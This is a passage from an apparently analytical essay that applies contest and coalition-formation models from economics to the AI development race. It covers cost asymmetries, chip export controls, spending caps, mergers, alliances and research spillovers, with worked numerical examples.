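Whether marginal costs rise for AI developers depends partly on their access to finance. Esteban and Ray point out that a member who can borrow without limit at a fixed interest rate has a constant cost per dollar. The cost rises for a developer that has used up its own cash and must offer investors better terms for each further billion. The marginal cost of researchers' time also rises as they have less of it to spare.

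However, the trio's advantage in this example comes from its resources as well as its numbers. Each member has its own budget, so together they can raise money more cheaply than the lone developer can. If the lone developer had as much money as all three combined, one more unit would cost it x/75, and the trio's chance of winning would fall to 50% for the public prize and 37% for the divided one. A coalition of many small AI firms therefore gains nothing from its numbers alone against one firm with the same total resources.

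### When numbers change what spending achieves

The number of members in a coalition may also affect how much progress it gets from its money. *Technological Determinants of the Group-Size Paradox* (Kolmar and Rommeswinkel, 2011) compares 10,000 people who demonstrate for ten hours with 100,000 who demonstrate for one. Both crowds demonstrate for a total of 100,000 hours, but they may have very different effects on politicians. The paper uses "group-size bias" to mean the gain or loss in effectiveness when more members provide the same total effort.

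Suppose a coalition of three developers races a lone developer, winning is worth 100 to each developer, and each extra dollar is equally costly to spend. In the model, the two sides still spend equal totals, so the odds depend only on how much progress each side gets from a given total. If the three developers get 20% more progress than the lone developer, their odds of winning are 1.2 to 1, a probability of about 55%. If poor coordination makes their money half as effective as the lone developer's, they win only one time in three.

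AI research could have either bias. Three laboratories can try different ideas at once, but three separate data centres may be less useful than one large one for training a single model. Rising marginal costs have a similar effect to a positive bias. With quadratic costs, three members who split a given cost equally achieve √3 times as much as one member who bears it all.

When members' stakes differ, adding a member can reduce a coalition's chance of winning. Suppose a coalition has two members, with stakes of 60 and 30, and Kolmar and Rommeswinkel's formula is used to remove any group-size bias. If members' inputs are perfect substitutes, a third member improves the coalition's chance only if its stake is above 60. If the inputs can hardly replace each other, a stake above 40 is enough, but a member with a smaller stake would contribute so little of an essential input that it would hold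 the others back.

### Which coalition commits first

The smaller coalition can sometimes reduce waste by being the first to announce how it will divide the prize. Balart, Flamand and colleagues, in *Sequential Choice of Sharing Rules in Collective Contests*, study coalitions that choose these rules before their members decide how much to spend. The results for three members against two, with constant costs and a prize of 100 that the winners divide, are these:

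| Who commits to a rule first | Trio's chance | Total spending | Trio keeps | Pair keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 80 | 8 | 12 |
| The pair | 50% | 75 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| The trio | 50% | 83.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

If the pair goes first, it chooses weaker rewards than it otherwise would, and the trio responds by weakening its own. If the trio goes first, it strengthens its rewards to discourage the pair. Both coalitions would rather have the pair go first than choose at the same time, so Balart and colleagues expect the pair to go first when the coalitions can choose the timing themselves.

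The order matters in the example only if a coalition can also collect money from its members and pay it out according to their contributions. If it can only divide the prize, total spending is 75 in every case. When much of the prize is public, these payments can make the smaller coalition give up. With five members against two and simultaneous choices, the pair gives up unless more than about 80% of the prize can be divided among the winners.

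A rule can influence rivals only if they can see it. Balart and colleagues give the example of American law firms, many of which publish their bonus policies in a directory.

### When one side pays more for progress

A coalition can also be stronger because each unit of progress costs it less. Suppose two unitary coalitions compete for 100, and B has to pay three times as much as A for the same progress. Let p be A's chance of winning. If either side spends 1% more, its chance rises by p(1 − p) percentage points. With a prize of 100, this is worth p(1 − p), and it costs the side one hundredth of what it already spends. Each side therefore spends 100p(1 − p), and total spending as a share of the prize is

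2p(1 − p).

Both sides spend the same amount of money, so A gets three times as much progress and wins three times in four.

| B's cost per unit, relative to A's | A's chance | Total spending | A keeps | B keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 44.4 | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 75% | 37.5 | 56.3 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 16.5 | 82.6 | 0.8 |

As with unequal stakes, spending falls as the gap widens. It falls faster in an all-pay auction, where average total spending drops from 100 to 33.3 when B's costs are three times A's.

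### Export controls on chips

Export controls on advanced chips raise the cost of computing power for the coalition that cannot buy them freely. That coalition may have to use slower chips, rent capacity abroad or develop its own hardware. The effect on total spending depends on which coalition had lower costs before the controls.

If coalitions A and B start with equal costs, controls that triple B's costs reduce total spending from 50 to 37.5. If B starts with half of A's costs, controls that double B's costs make the two equal and raise total spending from 44.4 to 50. Relaxing controls on a weaker coalition also increases rivalry. If its costs fall from three times its rival's to twice its rival's, total spending rises from 37.5 to 44.4.

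The form of the controls also affects spending. When B's costs triple, it spends 18.75 on progress that would otherwise have cost 6.25. The remaining 12.5 goes towards inferior equipment or ways around the controls, although part of it may only be a transfer to middlemen. A strict quota that let B buy 6.25 worth of chips at the ordinary price would reduce total spending to 25 without changing the odds.

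These savings do not account for the sales that controls take from chip makers or the computing power they take from ordinary customers in the restricted country. The calculation also holds costs fixed, but a restricted coalition has a strong reason to build its own chip industry. If it succeeds, the gap closes and spending rises again.

### Why a cap can raise total spending

*Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998) shows that a spending cap that applies equally to both sides can increase total spending in an all-pay auction between unequal rivals. The table gives average total spending when winning is worth 100 to A and 50 to B, and includes the basic Tullock contest for comparison.

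| Most that either side may spend | Total in the all-pay auction | A's chance in the all-pay auction | Total in the basic Tullock contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 37.5 | 75% | 33.3 |
| 40 | 37.5 | 75% | 33.3 |
| 24 | 48 | 50% | 33.3 |
| 20 | 40 | 50% | 31.6 |
| 10 | 20 | 50% | 20 |

Without a cap, B stays out half the time because A can always outspend it. Under a cap of 24, A cannot outspend a rival that also spends 24. B then has an even chance of winning a prize it values at 50. That chance is worth 25 to B, so spending 24 is worthwhile. In this example, any cap between 18.75 and 25 raises total spending. If v₁ is the larger stake and v₂ the smaller, this range is from v₂(v₁ + v₂)/(4v₁) to v₂/2.

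A cap can also bring in rivals that would otherwise have stayed out. If there is a third developer with a stake of 45, only the two strongest spend anything without a cap, and their total spending averages 37.5. With a cap of 14, all three spend 14, for a total of 42. Che and Gale suggest that limits on research spending could also raise total spending and might even bring an innovation forward. For AI, this would defeat the purpose of a cap meant to slow the race.

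The result that a spending cap can backfire depends heavily on modeling the race as an all-pay auction. Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, proves that it does not hold in the basic Tullock contest, where the side that spends less still has a chance of winning. Since the outcome of AI research is uncertain, a cap on AI spending is less likely to backfire than the all-pay model suggests.

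A government that sets a cap usually does not know the rivals' stakes. Matějka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere (2002), in *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, find that a lower cap may raise spending in a particular contest but always lowers the total expected before the stakes are known. The possibility that a lower cap raises spending is therefore a weaker argument against caps in general.

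The effect of a cap also depends on how strictly it is enforced. Kaplan and Wettstein's 2006 comment on *Caps on Political Lobbying* points out that many caps are flexible. American baseball and basketball teams, for instance, can exceed their salary caps if they pay a luxury tax. In an all-pay auction between rivals with the same costs, a flexible cap doesn't change what they spend, including penalties, because the stronger rival can still outbid the weaker one.

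In their reply, also titled *Caps on Political Lobbying* (2006), Che and Gale accept this but show that a flexible cap can still raise the total when rivals have different costs. In one of their examples, money is limited but rivals can also compete through effort. If the stronger rival relies more on money, the limit hurts it more, which narrows its advantage and intensifies the contest. A limit on computing power could have this effect if the leading developer relied on large training runs and its challenger on cleverer methods.

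### When an early lead keeps growing

A cost advantage that stays fixed lowers spending, but a lead in AI may grow. The leader could create feedback loops by using its income to buy more hardware and its models to improve the next generation of models. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, models two rival coalitions after one gains a head start in AI that can do all human work. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if these feedback loops keep widening the gap until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

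The model tracks how far the leader is ahead in technology, in the use of AI across its economy and in hardware. In a simplified version with plentiful hardware, let T be the technology gap and D the gap in use:

- change in T = βD − aT
- change in D = ρT − bD

Here β measures how much the leader learns from wider use, and ρ measures how strongly better technology encourages use. The terms a and b are the rates at which forces such as imitation close the gaps. The gaps keep growing if βρ is greater than ab. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, β and ρ are both 0.9 and a and b are both 0.2, so βρ is 0.81 and ab is 0.04. An early lead then grows even though the follower copies quickly.

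Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. In about a fifth of them, the gaps tended to close. In about half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. These proportions depend on the ranges of assumptions Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. About 2,500 of the simulations allowed technological progress to contribute directly to further progress, and 1,942 of these reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 others did.

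For those 2,024 cases, Sytsma tested policies the follower could adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to computing power and supply chains. "Ecosystem containment" uses standards and purchasing rules to limit where the leader's AI spreads. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap within 20 years.

| Policy | Does technology feed on its own progress? | Weak version | Medium version | Strong version |
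|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Yes | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Full-stack denial | No | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Yes | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | No | 10% | 15% | 19% |

Acting earlier helps most when technological progress speeds up further progress. In that case, strong denial prevents about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if the trailing coalition begins early enough. A coalition that waits for proof that the lead is permanent may therefore act too late to do much about it.

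This evidence supports early preparation more clearly than any particular policy, and Sytsma does not recommend one. The success rates for cases without self-feeding technology come from only about 80 simulations. In the model, the policies also cost the follower nothing, and the leader does not retaliate. A real follower could use denial only if it controlled something the leader needed, such as essential materials or equipment.

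In the basic Tullock contest, a trailing coalition whose costs are three times the leader's expects to gain 6.25 from a prize of 100, net of its own spending. If it could double the leader's costs, it would expect to gain 16, so it should be willing to pay up to 9.75 to do so. But this would also narrow the gap between the coalitions and raise their total spending from 37.5 to 48, before counting the cost of the policy itself. Raising a rival's costs therefore tends to intensify the race when the trailing coalition does it and to dampen the race when the leader does.

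If leads compound, the follower also has more at stake early on, because falling behind makes later rounds harder to win. With a hundredfold income gap, a leader that invested 10% of its income in hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire income every year. A follower that expects the gap to grow that large has good reason to spend heavily while it is still small, but if it expects technology to spread quickly, it can save money by waiting and copying the leader.

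## What changes when members can join, leave or merge

So far we have assumed that nobody joins, leaves or changes coalition in response to the contest. But a developer that faces an expensive race might buy a competitor, look for a partner or give up. Each of these moves changes how much the others spend, which affects whether the move is worth making.

### When two of three developers join forces

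Suppose three equally skilled developers, A, B and C, compete for a prize of 100 under the basic Tullock rule. If they compete alone, each spends 22.2, for a total of 66.7, and expects a net gain of 11.1.

If A and B merge into one company with a single budget, two equal rivals remain and each spends 25. The merged company expects to keep 25, or 12.5 for each partner. C also expects to keep 25, more than twice as much as before, although it took no part in the merger.

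A and B could instead keep separate budgets and agree to split the prize equally. Winning is then worth 50 to each partner and 100 to C, so the formula for unequal stakes gives total spending of 50 · 100/150 = 33.3. The partners together spend 11.1 and win one time in three. Each receives 16.7 on average, spends 5.6 and keeps 11.1, the same amount it would keep on its own.

If A and B cannot agree on shares, they will fight over the prize after winning it. Each would spend 25 on that fight and expect a net gain of 25, so winning the race is worth only 25 to each partner, while it is worth 100 to the third developer. With these stakes, the three developers spend a total of 20 on the race, and the partners win one time in five. Their fight costs 50 when it happens, or 10 on average. *Stable alliance formation in distributional conflict* (Garfinkel, 2002) derives a general formula for such cases,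 which here gives each partner an expected gain of only 3.

| Arrangement | Total spending | Each partner keeps | C keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three compete alone | 66.7 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| A and B merge into one company | 50 | 12.5 | 25 |
| A and B choose separately and split equally | 33.3 | 11.1 | 44.4 |
| A and B fight over the prize afterwards | 30 | 3 | 64 |
| All three merge and split equally | 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

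A coalition of two lowers total spending in every case, but C gains much more from it than the partners do. Sánchez-Pagés (2007), in *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Contests*, proves that outsiders always gain when two coalitions merge, provided that the prize's total value to a coalition does not rise with the coalition's size. Each developer would therefore like the other two to form a coalition.

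Mergers are even less profitable when there are more rivals. Four equal developers each expect to keep 6.25. If two of them merge, the new company faces two rivals and expects to keep 11.1, less than the 12.5 the two expected in total before merging. With ten equal developers, a merger is profitable only if at least eight of them join. The merged company spends less than its members did separately, so the outsiders win more often.

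A looser coalition does even worse. If two of four developers keep separate budgets and split the prize equally, they both stop spending. The two outsiders spend 50 between them, and at that level the first unit of spending by either partner would earn that partner no more than it costs.

### The alliance formation puzzle

Members of a coalition may free ride during the race and fight each other after it. In *The alliance formation puzzle and capacity constraints*, Konrad and Kovenock (2009) treat it as a puzzle that coalitions form despite these disadvantages.

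Joan Esteban and József Sákovics found in 2003 that rising marginal costs are not enough to solve the puzzle, even though they let partners divide the most expensive part of their effort. *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests* (Konishi and Pan, 2021) describes Esteban and Sákovics's model, in which three players have quadratic costs and the winning partners must still compete for the prize. With such costs, each of our three developers would keep 22.2 alone, but A and B would each keep only 15.1 as partners.

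A full merger avoids both disadvantages because it leaves a single budget and a single owner of the prize. Companies that stay separate have to rely on each other's promises. Suppose A and B agree to spend 12.5 each, which together matches what a merged company would spend, and to split the prize equally. If A breaks the agreement and spends nothing, the coalition's chance of winning falls from one half to one third. A's expected gain rises from 12.5 to 16.7, while B's falls to 4.2. The agreement holds only if the penalty for breaking it is larger than the 4.2 A would gain by doing so.

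Firms can write such a penalty into a contract, but states usually cannot take each other to court. In some political models, signing a treaty commits a government because abandoning an ally would damage its reputation. *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts* (Bloch, 2010) surveys these models and the historical evidence. A 1980 study found that allies kept their commitments 27% of the time. Later researchers checked what each treaty required and put the figure at about 75%. Military treaties differ from agreements about chips, but the correction suggests that precise terms matter when judging whether a partner is reliable.

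### What can make a coalition worth joining

Konrad and Kovenock suggest that partners' limited budgets may explain the puzzle. In an all-pay auction for a prize of 100, suppose A can spend up to 40 in any round, while B and C can spend up to 25 each. If all three compete alone, A can secure the prize by spending just over 25, so A expects a net gain of 75 and the others expect none.

If B and C pool their money, they can spend up to 50 and outbid A. After winning, they would compete with each other, each spending its whole 25 for an even chance at the prize. Each would expect a net gain of 25 from that contest, so beating A is worth 50 to the pair. They can beat A by spending just over 40, which leaves each with an expected gain of about 5 and A with none.

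This works only if the weaker developers have budgets between 20 and 30 each. Below 20, they could not outspend A even together. Above 30, they would spend so much fighting each other that beating A would not be worth the cost. Their coalition also makes the race far more wasteful, raising average total spending from 25 to 90, because A can no longer win easily.

Complementary inputs can lower the partners' costs. In Konishi and Pan's model, partners get more from a given sum when they bring different things to the race, as a chip designer and a model developer might. If this makes A and B's money twice as effective as C's and they split the prize equally, each partner keeps 18.8 instead of 11.1, and total spending is 37.5. If they have to fight over the prize afterwards, however, their money must be more than five times as effective as C's for the coalition to leave them better off.

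In Konishi and Pan's model, everyone chooses a coalition freely. When inputs are only weakly complementary, members leave to compete alone. When inputs are very strongly complementary, everyone joins the same coalition and then competes within it for the prize, so joining together saves nothing. At intermediate levels of complementarity, two coalitions of similar size can last, and all members do better than they would without coalitions.

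Partners can also share technology without sharing the prize. *Alliances and Technological Partnerships in Contests* (2026) compares coalitions with partnerships that reduce the cost of each further unit of effort, and examines when such partnerships can hold a larger coalition together. If A and B cut their costs by 20% but still compete separately, each keeps 14.8, more than after a merger. C's gain falls from 11.1 to 5.3, and total spending falls only slightly, from 66.7 to 65.1. Developers may therefore prefer shared tools or joint purchasing to a merger, even though a merger would reduce spending more.

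A common rival gives potential partners another reason to cooperate. In *Alliance Mechanisms in General Lotto Games*, Shah and Marden (2026) study two players who compete against the same rival in separate sets of contests. In one of their examples, rescaled here, the rival has a budget of 100. One firm has 40 and competes with the rival for markets worth 120, while a richer firm has 160 and competes for markets worth 100. The poorer firm can expect to win markets worth 27, and the richer one markets worth 96.

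If the richer firm gives 69 of its budget to the poorer one, the richer firm can expect to win 100 and the poorer firm 65. The gift makes it worthwhile for the rival to spend its entire budget against the poorer firm, so the richer firm wins its own markets unopposed. The budgets in this model are fixed, and the gift changes only who spends the money. A large technology firm could finance a start-up that challenges one of its own competitors for the same reason.

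Partners who share an enemy may still fear each other. Niou and Zeigler model this situation in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*. In their model, this fear makes partners commit more resources early and free ride less, so they are more likely to win. The weaker partner commits a larger proportion of its resources than the stronger one, contrary to Olson's prediction that the stronger partner bears a disproportionate share of the burden.

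### Who joins, and what happens to spending

The examples so far start with a coalition of two particular developers. Models of coalition formation predict who would join whom. Their predictions depend on whether a coalition can refuse new members, how it divides the prize, and what the others do when a member leaves.

*On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests* (Skaperdas, 1998) models three players with fixed resources, two of whom form a coalition if both gain from it. If the coalition wins, its members compete with each other for the prize. Under the basic Tullock rule, a coalition of two out of three equal players wins two thirds of the time, and each member then has an even chance against the other. Each has the same one-third chance of getting the prize as before, so they have no reason to cooperate.

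Partners gain only if pooling has increasing returns, meaning the coalition is stronger than the sum of its parts. Suppose three players have equal resources and strength equals the square of resources. Two players who pool their resources then have four times the strength of the third. They win 80% of the time, so each has a 40% chance of getting the prize. Total spending does not change, because each player has a fixed amount to spend.

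Skaperdas also finds that the weaker players tend to unite against the strongest. Bloch reports an example by Tan and Wang in which the three players have resources of 60, 50 and 20. With strength again equal to the square of resources, a coalition of the two weaker players lowers the strongest player's chance of winning from 55% to 42% and raises the middle player's from 38% to 50%. With four players, Tan and Wang predict that three unite against the strongest if it has more resources than the two weakest combined. Otherwise, the players form two pairs.

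Strong players may also be reluctant to take partners. Konrad and Morath (2018) study two potential partners who choose whether to ally or stand alone without knowing each other's strength. A strong player would rather stand alone, so standing alone suggests strength. Weak players therefore also have a reason to stand alone, to deceive their rivals.

In a 1995 model by Baik and Shogren, which Bloch and Sánchez-Pagés both describe, players choose how much to spend. Anyone may join a single coalition, which then decides how strongly members' shares of the prize depend on their contributions. Everyone else competes alone.

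Suppose the coalition has m members, there are k outsiders, and a fraction t of the prize remains after all spending. Each outsider does best to spend until its chance of winning equals t. The coalition therefore wins with probability 1 − kt. Since it spends in proportion to its chance of winning, it expects to keep

100 · t(1 − kt).

The coalition's sharing rule determines t. The coalition gains the most when t is 1/(2k), which gives it an even chance of winning. Each member then keeps 100/(4km), and each outsider keeps 100/(4k²).

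With ten developers, the coalition attracts new members until it has six. Each member then keeps 1.04, up from 1 when all ten compete alone, and each outsider keeps 1.56. The coalition stays at six because a member that left would keep only 1 and an outsider that joined would keep only 1.19. Total spending falls only from 90 to 87.5. Unlike a merger, this coalition never leaves its members worse off than competing alone, because a visible rule that rewards contributions lets it commit to spending more.

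In a 1997 model by Baik and Sanghack Lee, all players belong to one of two coalitions and can move freely between them. If six developers split four to two, each member of the larger coalition keeps 1.4 and each member of the smaller one keeps 5.6. One developer then moves from the larger coalition to the smaller one, and with three in each, everyone keeps 2.8. Because both coalitions reward contributions so strongly, total spending is 83.3 before and after the move, the same as if all six competed alone.

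Their 2001 model allows more coalitions, and Garfinkel explains how this can make everyone worse off. With more than two coalitions, each does best by giving its winning member the whole prize plus a bonus from the other members. If ten developers form five pairs, the winner gets the prize of 100 plus 7.5 from its partner. This raises total spending to 97.5 and leaves each developer with only 0.25. Members do better when only one coalition forms and shares part of its prize, which brings back the coalition of six.

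Garfinkel's own model predicts that several coalitions will form and that total spending will be lower. Her coalitions are also open to anyone, but members cannot agree on shares beforehand and must fight each other over the prize. Four developers who would each keep 6.25 alone can each keep 9.4 by forming two pairs, and total spending falls from 75 to 62.5.

If one of the four developers leaves its partner and the other pair stays together, the two developers now on their own each have a stake of 100, while each member of the pair has a stake of only 25. The pair stops spending, and the developer that left expects to keep 25. But the pair now has good reason to split up too, after which all four compete alone and each keeps 6.25. A developer that foresees this will stay with its partner.

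Garfinkel finds that equal coalitions are stable in this sense if there are at least two. With three, five or seven developers, no coalition with two or more members is stable. She acknowledges that the argument may seem ad hoc, because the model does not specify how the other coalitions would break up. A developer that could win the race before the others reacted would have less reason to stay in its coalition.

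The table compares the predictions for ten developers and a prize of 100. The rules set in advance are the ones each coalition would choose for its own benefit.

| Arrangement | How members share | Total spending | Each member keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coalitions | – | 90 | 1 |
| One coalition of six | Rule set in advance | 87.5 | 1.04 |
| Two coalitions of five | Rule set in advance | 90 | 1 |
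| Two coalitions of five | Fight afterwards | 82 | 1.8 |
| Five pairs | Rule set in advance | 97.5 | 0.25 |
| Five pairs | Fight afterwards | 70 | 3 |

Whether coalitions reduce waste depends more on how they share the prize than on how many form. Five pairs can produce either the highest or the lowest total in the table, depending on how they share it.

Bloch, Sánchez-Pagés and Soubeyran (2006) ask when everyone will join one coalition and stop competing. In one version of their model, a player proposes a coalition, which forms only if all its proposed members agree. Marginal costs rise with spending, and members of the winning coalition split the prize equally.

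An example with three developers and quadratic costs shows why peace can result. If all three join, each keeps 33.3 and nobody spends anything. A developer that stood alone would keep 37.5 if the other two formed a pair. But each member of the pair would keep only 21.9, slightly less than the 22.2 it would keep if all three stood alone. The other two would therefore not form the pair, and the first developer would also keep only 22.2, so it does better to propose that all three join.

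Peace is less secure if the remaining members stay together when one leaves. Sánchez-Pagés finds that all players then end up competing alone if marginal costs are constant. In the three-developer example with constant costs, a developer that leaves the full coalition would keep 44.4 if the other two share the prize equally but choose their spending separately, 25 if they act as one company, and 11.1 if they split up. Leaving is therefore worthwhile only in the first case.

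The savings in these models go to the rivals. If all AI developers merged, they would stop spending money to beat each other, but customers could lose low prices and useful products.

### Newcomers and the cost of entry

A merger may also attract new competitors. Suppose it costs 10 to enter a race for a prize of 100. Three equal developers enter, since each keeps 11.1 before paying this cost, but a fourth would keep only 6.25 and stays out. If two of the three merge, a newcomer can expect 11.1 and enters. Spending returns to 66.7, and the newcomer's entry cost adds another 10. The merged partners keep 5.6 each, half of what each kept before the merger.

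Mergers can therefore reduce waste in the long run only if it is hard for new rivals to enter. The high cost of training a competitive AI model probably keeps most start-ups out, but it is less of an obstacle to a large technology firm that already owns data centres.

Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2020), in *Entry in group contests*, study contests in which members of a coalition must give up another opportunity if they want to compete. Members who stay out do not share in the prize. The coalition whose member makes the largest single effort wins. Each member knows only their own stake when deciding whether to enter.

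With one potential participant on each side, the model becomes a contest between individuals. Suppose each developer's stake is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100, and each could earn 25 elsewhere. Each enters only if its stake is above 50. A developer with a stake of 50 wins only if the other stays out, which happens half the time, so entering is worth 25, the same as it could earn elsewhere. Average total spending is 16.7 if the entrants learn nothing about each other, and 15.2 if they learn who has entered and what each has at stake.

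Information has a different effect inside larger coalitions. If participants learn only about their own partners, the one with the largest stake knows it must make the effort, because the others will rely on it. This reduces free riding and always raises total spending in the model. If participants also learn about the other coalitions, more participants enter, but total spending may rise or fall. A government that wants its firms to coordinate could therefore increase spending by telling each firm what the others are planning.

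### Fewer firms sharing the same resources

The number of firms can affect how they use their resources even when it does not affect how much they have. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Resources put into safety make a catastrophe less likely, while those put into speed improve a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks.

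Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms leads them to devote more of it to speed. A much simpler contest shows why. Suppose n firms share the pool equally, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending on speed. If a firm devotes a fraction s of its resources to speed, its AI is safe with probability 1 − s. The winner gets the prize only if its AI is safe.

If a firm raises its spending on speed by 1%, its chance of winning rises by (1 − 1/n)%, while its probability of safety falls by s/(1 − s)%. The firm stops when these are equal, which gives

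s = (n − 1)/(2n − 1).

| Firms sharing the pool | Part spent on speed | Probability that the winner's AI is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 43% | 57% |
| 10 | 47% | 53% |

When more firms compete, each starts with a smaller chance of winning, so a larger share of what it gains from extra speed comes from its rivals' losses. Merging four firms into two would reduce spending on speed from 43% to 33% of the pool without reducing total spending. Someone who looks only at total spending can therefore miss an important effect of consolidation.

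In the full model, a catastrophe also harms the firms that did not cause it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical number of firms, each keeps racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for it. Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work.

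Giving each firm more resources always makes the expected arrival of AGI earlier, but the effect on the danger depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both progress and safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude only that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments. If a merger attracted more money from investors, it would increase total resources, so the comparison with fixed resources would no longer apply.

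### How well fixed membership fits the AI industry

Fixed membership is a reasonable approximation when a developer sets its budget for the next quarter, since a merger or a deal with a new chip supplier usually takes longer to arrange. It is much less suitable for a race that lasts several years. The formation models discussed above also make the stronger assumption that each player belongs to exactly one coalition at a time.

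Amazon does not fit this assumption, because it has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose an investor owns 20% of one developer and 10% of its rival, and the winner's prize is worth 100. The investor gets 20 if the first developer wins and 10 if the second does, so it gains only 10 more if the first wins. This gives it less reason to fund spending that only helps one beat the other. But if it also sells them computing power, it may profit from their spending whoever wins.

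A supplier that sells to every side has an even weaker interest in a particular winner. A chip maker that keeps half of what developers spend as profit would earn 33.3 from three equal developers, but only 25 if two of them merged. It could therefore afford to pay up to 8.3 to prevent the merger, for example by investing in one of the two partners. Outsiders would find it hard to tell such an investment from an ordinary bet on that developer's success.

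Researchers can change coalitions more easily than companies can, and a researcher who moves between rivals affects both of them. Suppose A and B each have 25 units of effective effort, and one researcher contributes one unit. If A hires her from a university, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 51%. If A hires her from B, it rises to 52%, because B also loses a unit. A should therefore be willing to pay about twice as much to hire her from B, and B should be willing to pay as much to keep her. This may help explain the very large pay offers in AI, although most of that money is a transfer to researchers rather than wasted resources.

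The same calculation applies to a country or supplier that could switch its exclusive support from one coalition to another. In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) argues that a few firms and countries control essential parts of the AI supply chain, and that no state apart from the United States and China could realistically secure all of them independently. Other states can only choose among forms of "managed dependency" by selecting foreign suppliers, using more than one where possible and negotiating the terms.

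On this view, most states are not permanent members of an American or Chinese coalition. Späth thinks they can obtain sufficiently good AI without building the most advanced models, because openly available models have repeatedly caught up with those within months. If so, they have little reason to pay for either side's victory, but both sides have reason to compete for their support. The United States and China might offer them cheap chips, investment or access to models. Such offers are partly useful to the countries that receive them, but a model with two fixed coalitions would leave the offers out.

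State coalitions also include firms that compete with one another domestically. Späth reports that the American military used Anthropic's Claude models and software from the data company Palantir to help select targets in Iran in February 2026. Anthropic was then contributing to American military power while competing with other American developers for customers and researchers. A calculation can't account for both if it treats the United States as a single coalition or every developer as independent.

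## When rival coalitions share benefits or dangers

In the cases so far, the losing coalition gains nothing from its rival's victory, which is unlikely in AI. A country that loses the race can probably still buy the winner's models and read some of its research. It would also suffer if the winner lost control of a dangerous system. Both possibilities change what a coalition gains by winning, and therefore how much it spends.

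A group-specific public good, such as shared protection against cyberattacks, benefits only the winning coalition, while a new drug discovered with the winner's AI may reach patients in both coalitions. Economists use the term "spillover" for a benefit that reaches a rival, whether it comes from one side's victory or from its research during the race.

### When the loser keeps part of the prize

Suppose that winning is worth 100 to each of two equal developers, and that the loser gets a benefit of 40 from the winner's technology. If A spends x, B spends y and A's chance of winning is p, A's expected gain is

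100p + 40(1 − p) − x = 40 + 60p − x.

A gets at least 40 whether it wins or loses, so it spends only to win the other 60. Under the basic Tullock rule, A stops increasing its spending, x, when 60y/(x + y)² = 1, where y is B's spending. B faces the same condition, so each spends 15. Total spending is 30, compared with 50 when the loser gets nothing.

This calculation assumes that the loser's benefit does not reduce the winner's. If the winner instead had to give the loser 40 of its 100, it would keep 60 and the stake would be only 20. The developers would then spend 10 in total.

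### When research helps the rival

Research can also help a rival before anyone has won. Suppose that a quarter of each developer's effort benefits the other, for example because researchers change jobs or publish their results. A's effective effort is then x + y/4, and B's is y + x/4. Together these add up to 1.25(x + y), so A's chance of winning is

(x + y/4) / (1.25(x + y)).

One more unit of spending by A raises this chance by 0.75y/(1.25(x + y)²), which is 0.6y/(x + y)². With a prize of 100, A therefore stops adding spending when 60y/(x + y)² = 1. This is the same condition as before, so each developer again spends 15 and the total is 30.

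More generally, if a fraction s of each side's effort reaches the other, total spending is 50(1 − s)/(1 + s). When s is 1, neither developer can get ahead by spending more, so both stop spending.

The two kinds of sharing have different effects on research. In the table, effective research includes what each developer learns from the other.

| | Total spending | Effective research, both developers | Each expects to keep |
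|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| The loser keeps 40 | 30 | 30 | 55 |
| A quarter of effort reaches the rival | 30 | 37.5 | 35 |

Lower spending hurts customers if the research is useful to them. Suppose each unit of effective research benefits them by 1.2. When the loser keeps 40, the developers spend 20 less but customers lose 24, which offsets part of what the loser gains. When a quarter of effort reaches the rival, the developers also spend 20 less, but customers lose only 15.

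### Who would choose to share?

If both developers share their findings, each expects to keep 35, compared with 25 if both are secretive. But neither necessarily wants to share. The table shows their expected gains, with A's first, if each developer announces, before either sets its budget, whether it will publish a quarter of its research.

| | B publishes | B keeps its research secret |
|---|---|---|
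| **A publishes** | 35 and 35 | 24.7 and 35.8 |
| **A keeps its research secret** | 35.8 and 24.7 | 25 and 25 |

This is a mild prisoner's dilemma. Secrecy gains a developer only 0.8 if its rival publishes, because the rival responds by spending more. The temptation is much larger if A can hide its findings after B has set its budget at 15. A's chance of winning then rises to 56% even if it also spends 15, so it gains at least 5.6. An agreement to share research is therefore easier to keep if each side can tell when the other withholds findings.

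### Joint research

In a race for a fixed prize, less research saves money, but when research lowers production costs, less of it may mean higher costs and higher prices. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, a 1988 paper by Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin, models two firms that first do research to lower their production costs and then compete for customers. Part of each firm's cost reduction also reaches its rival.

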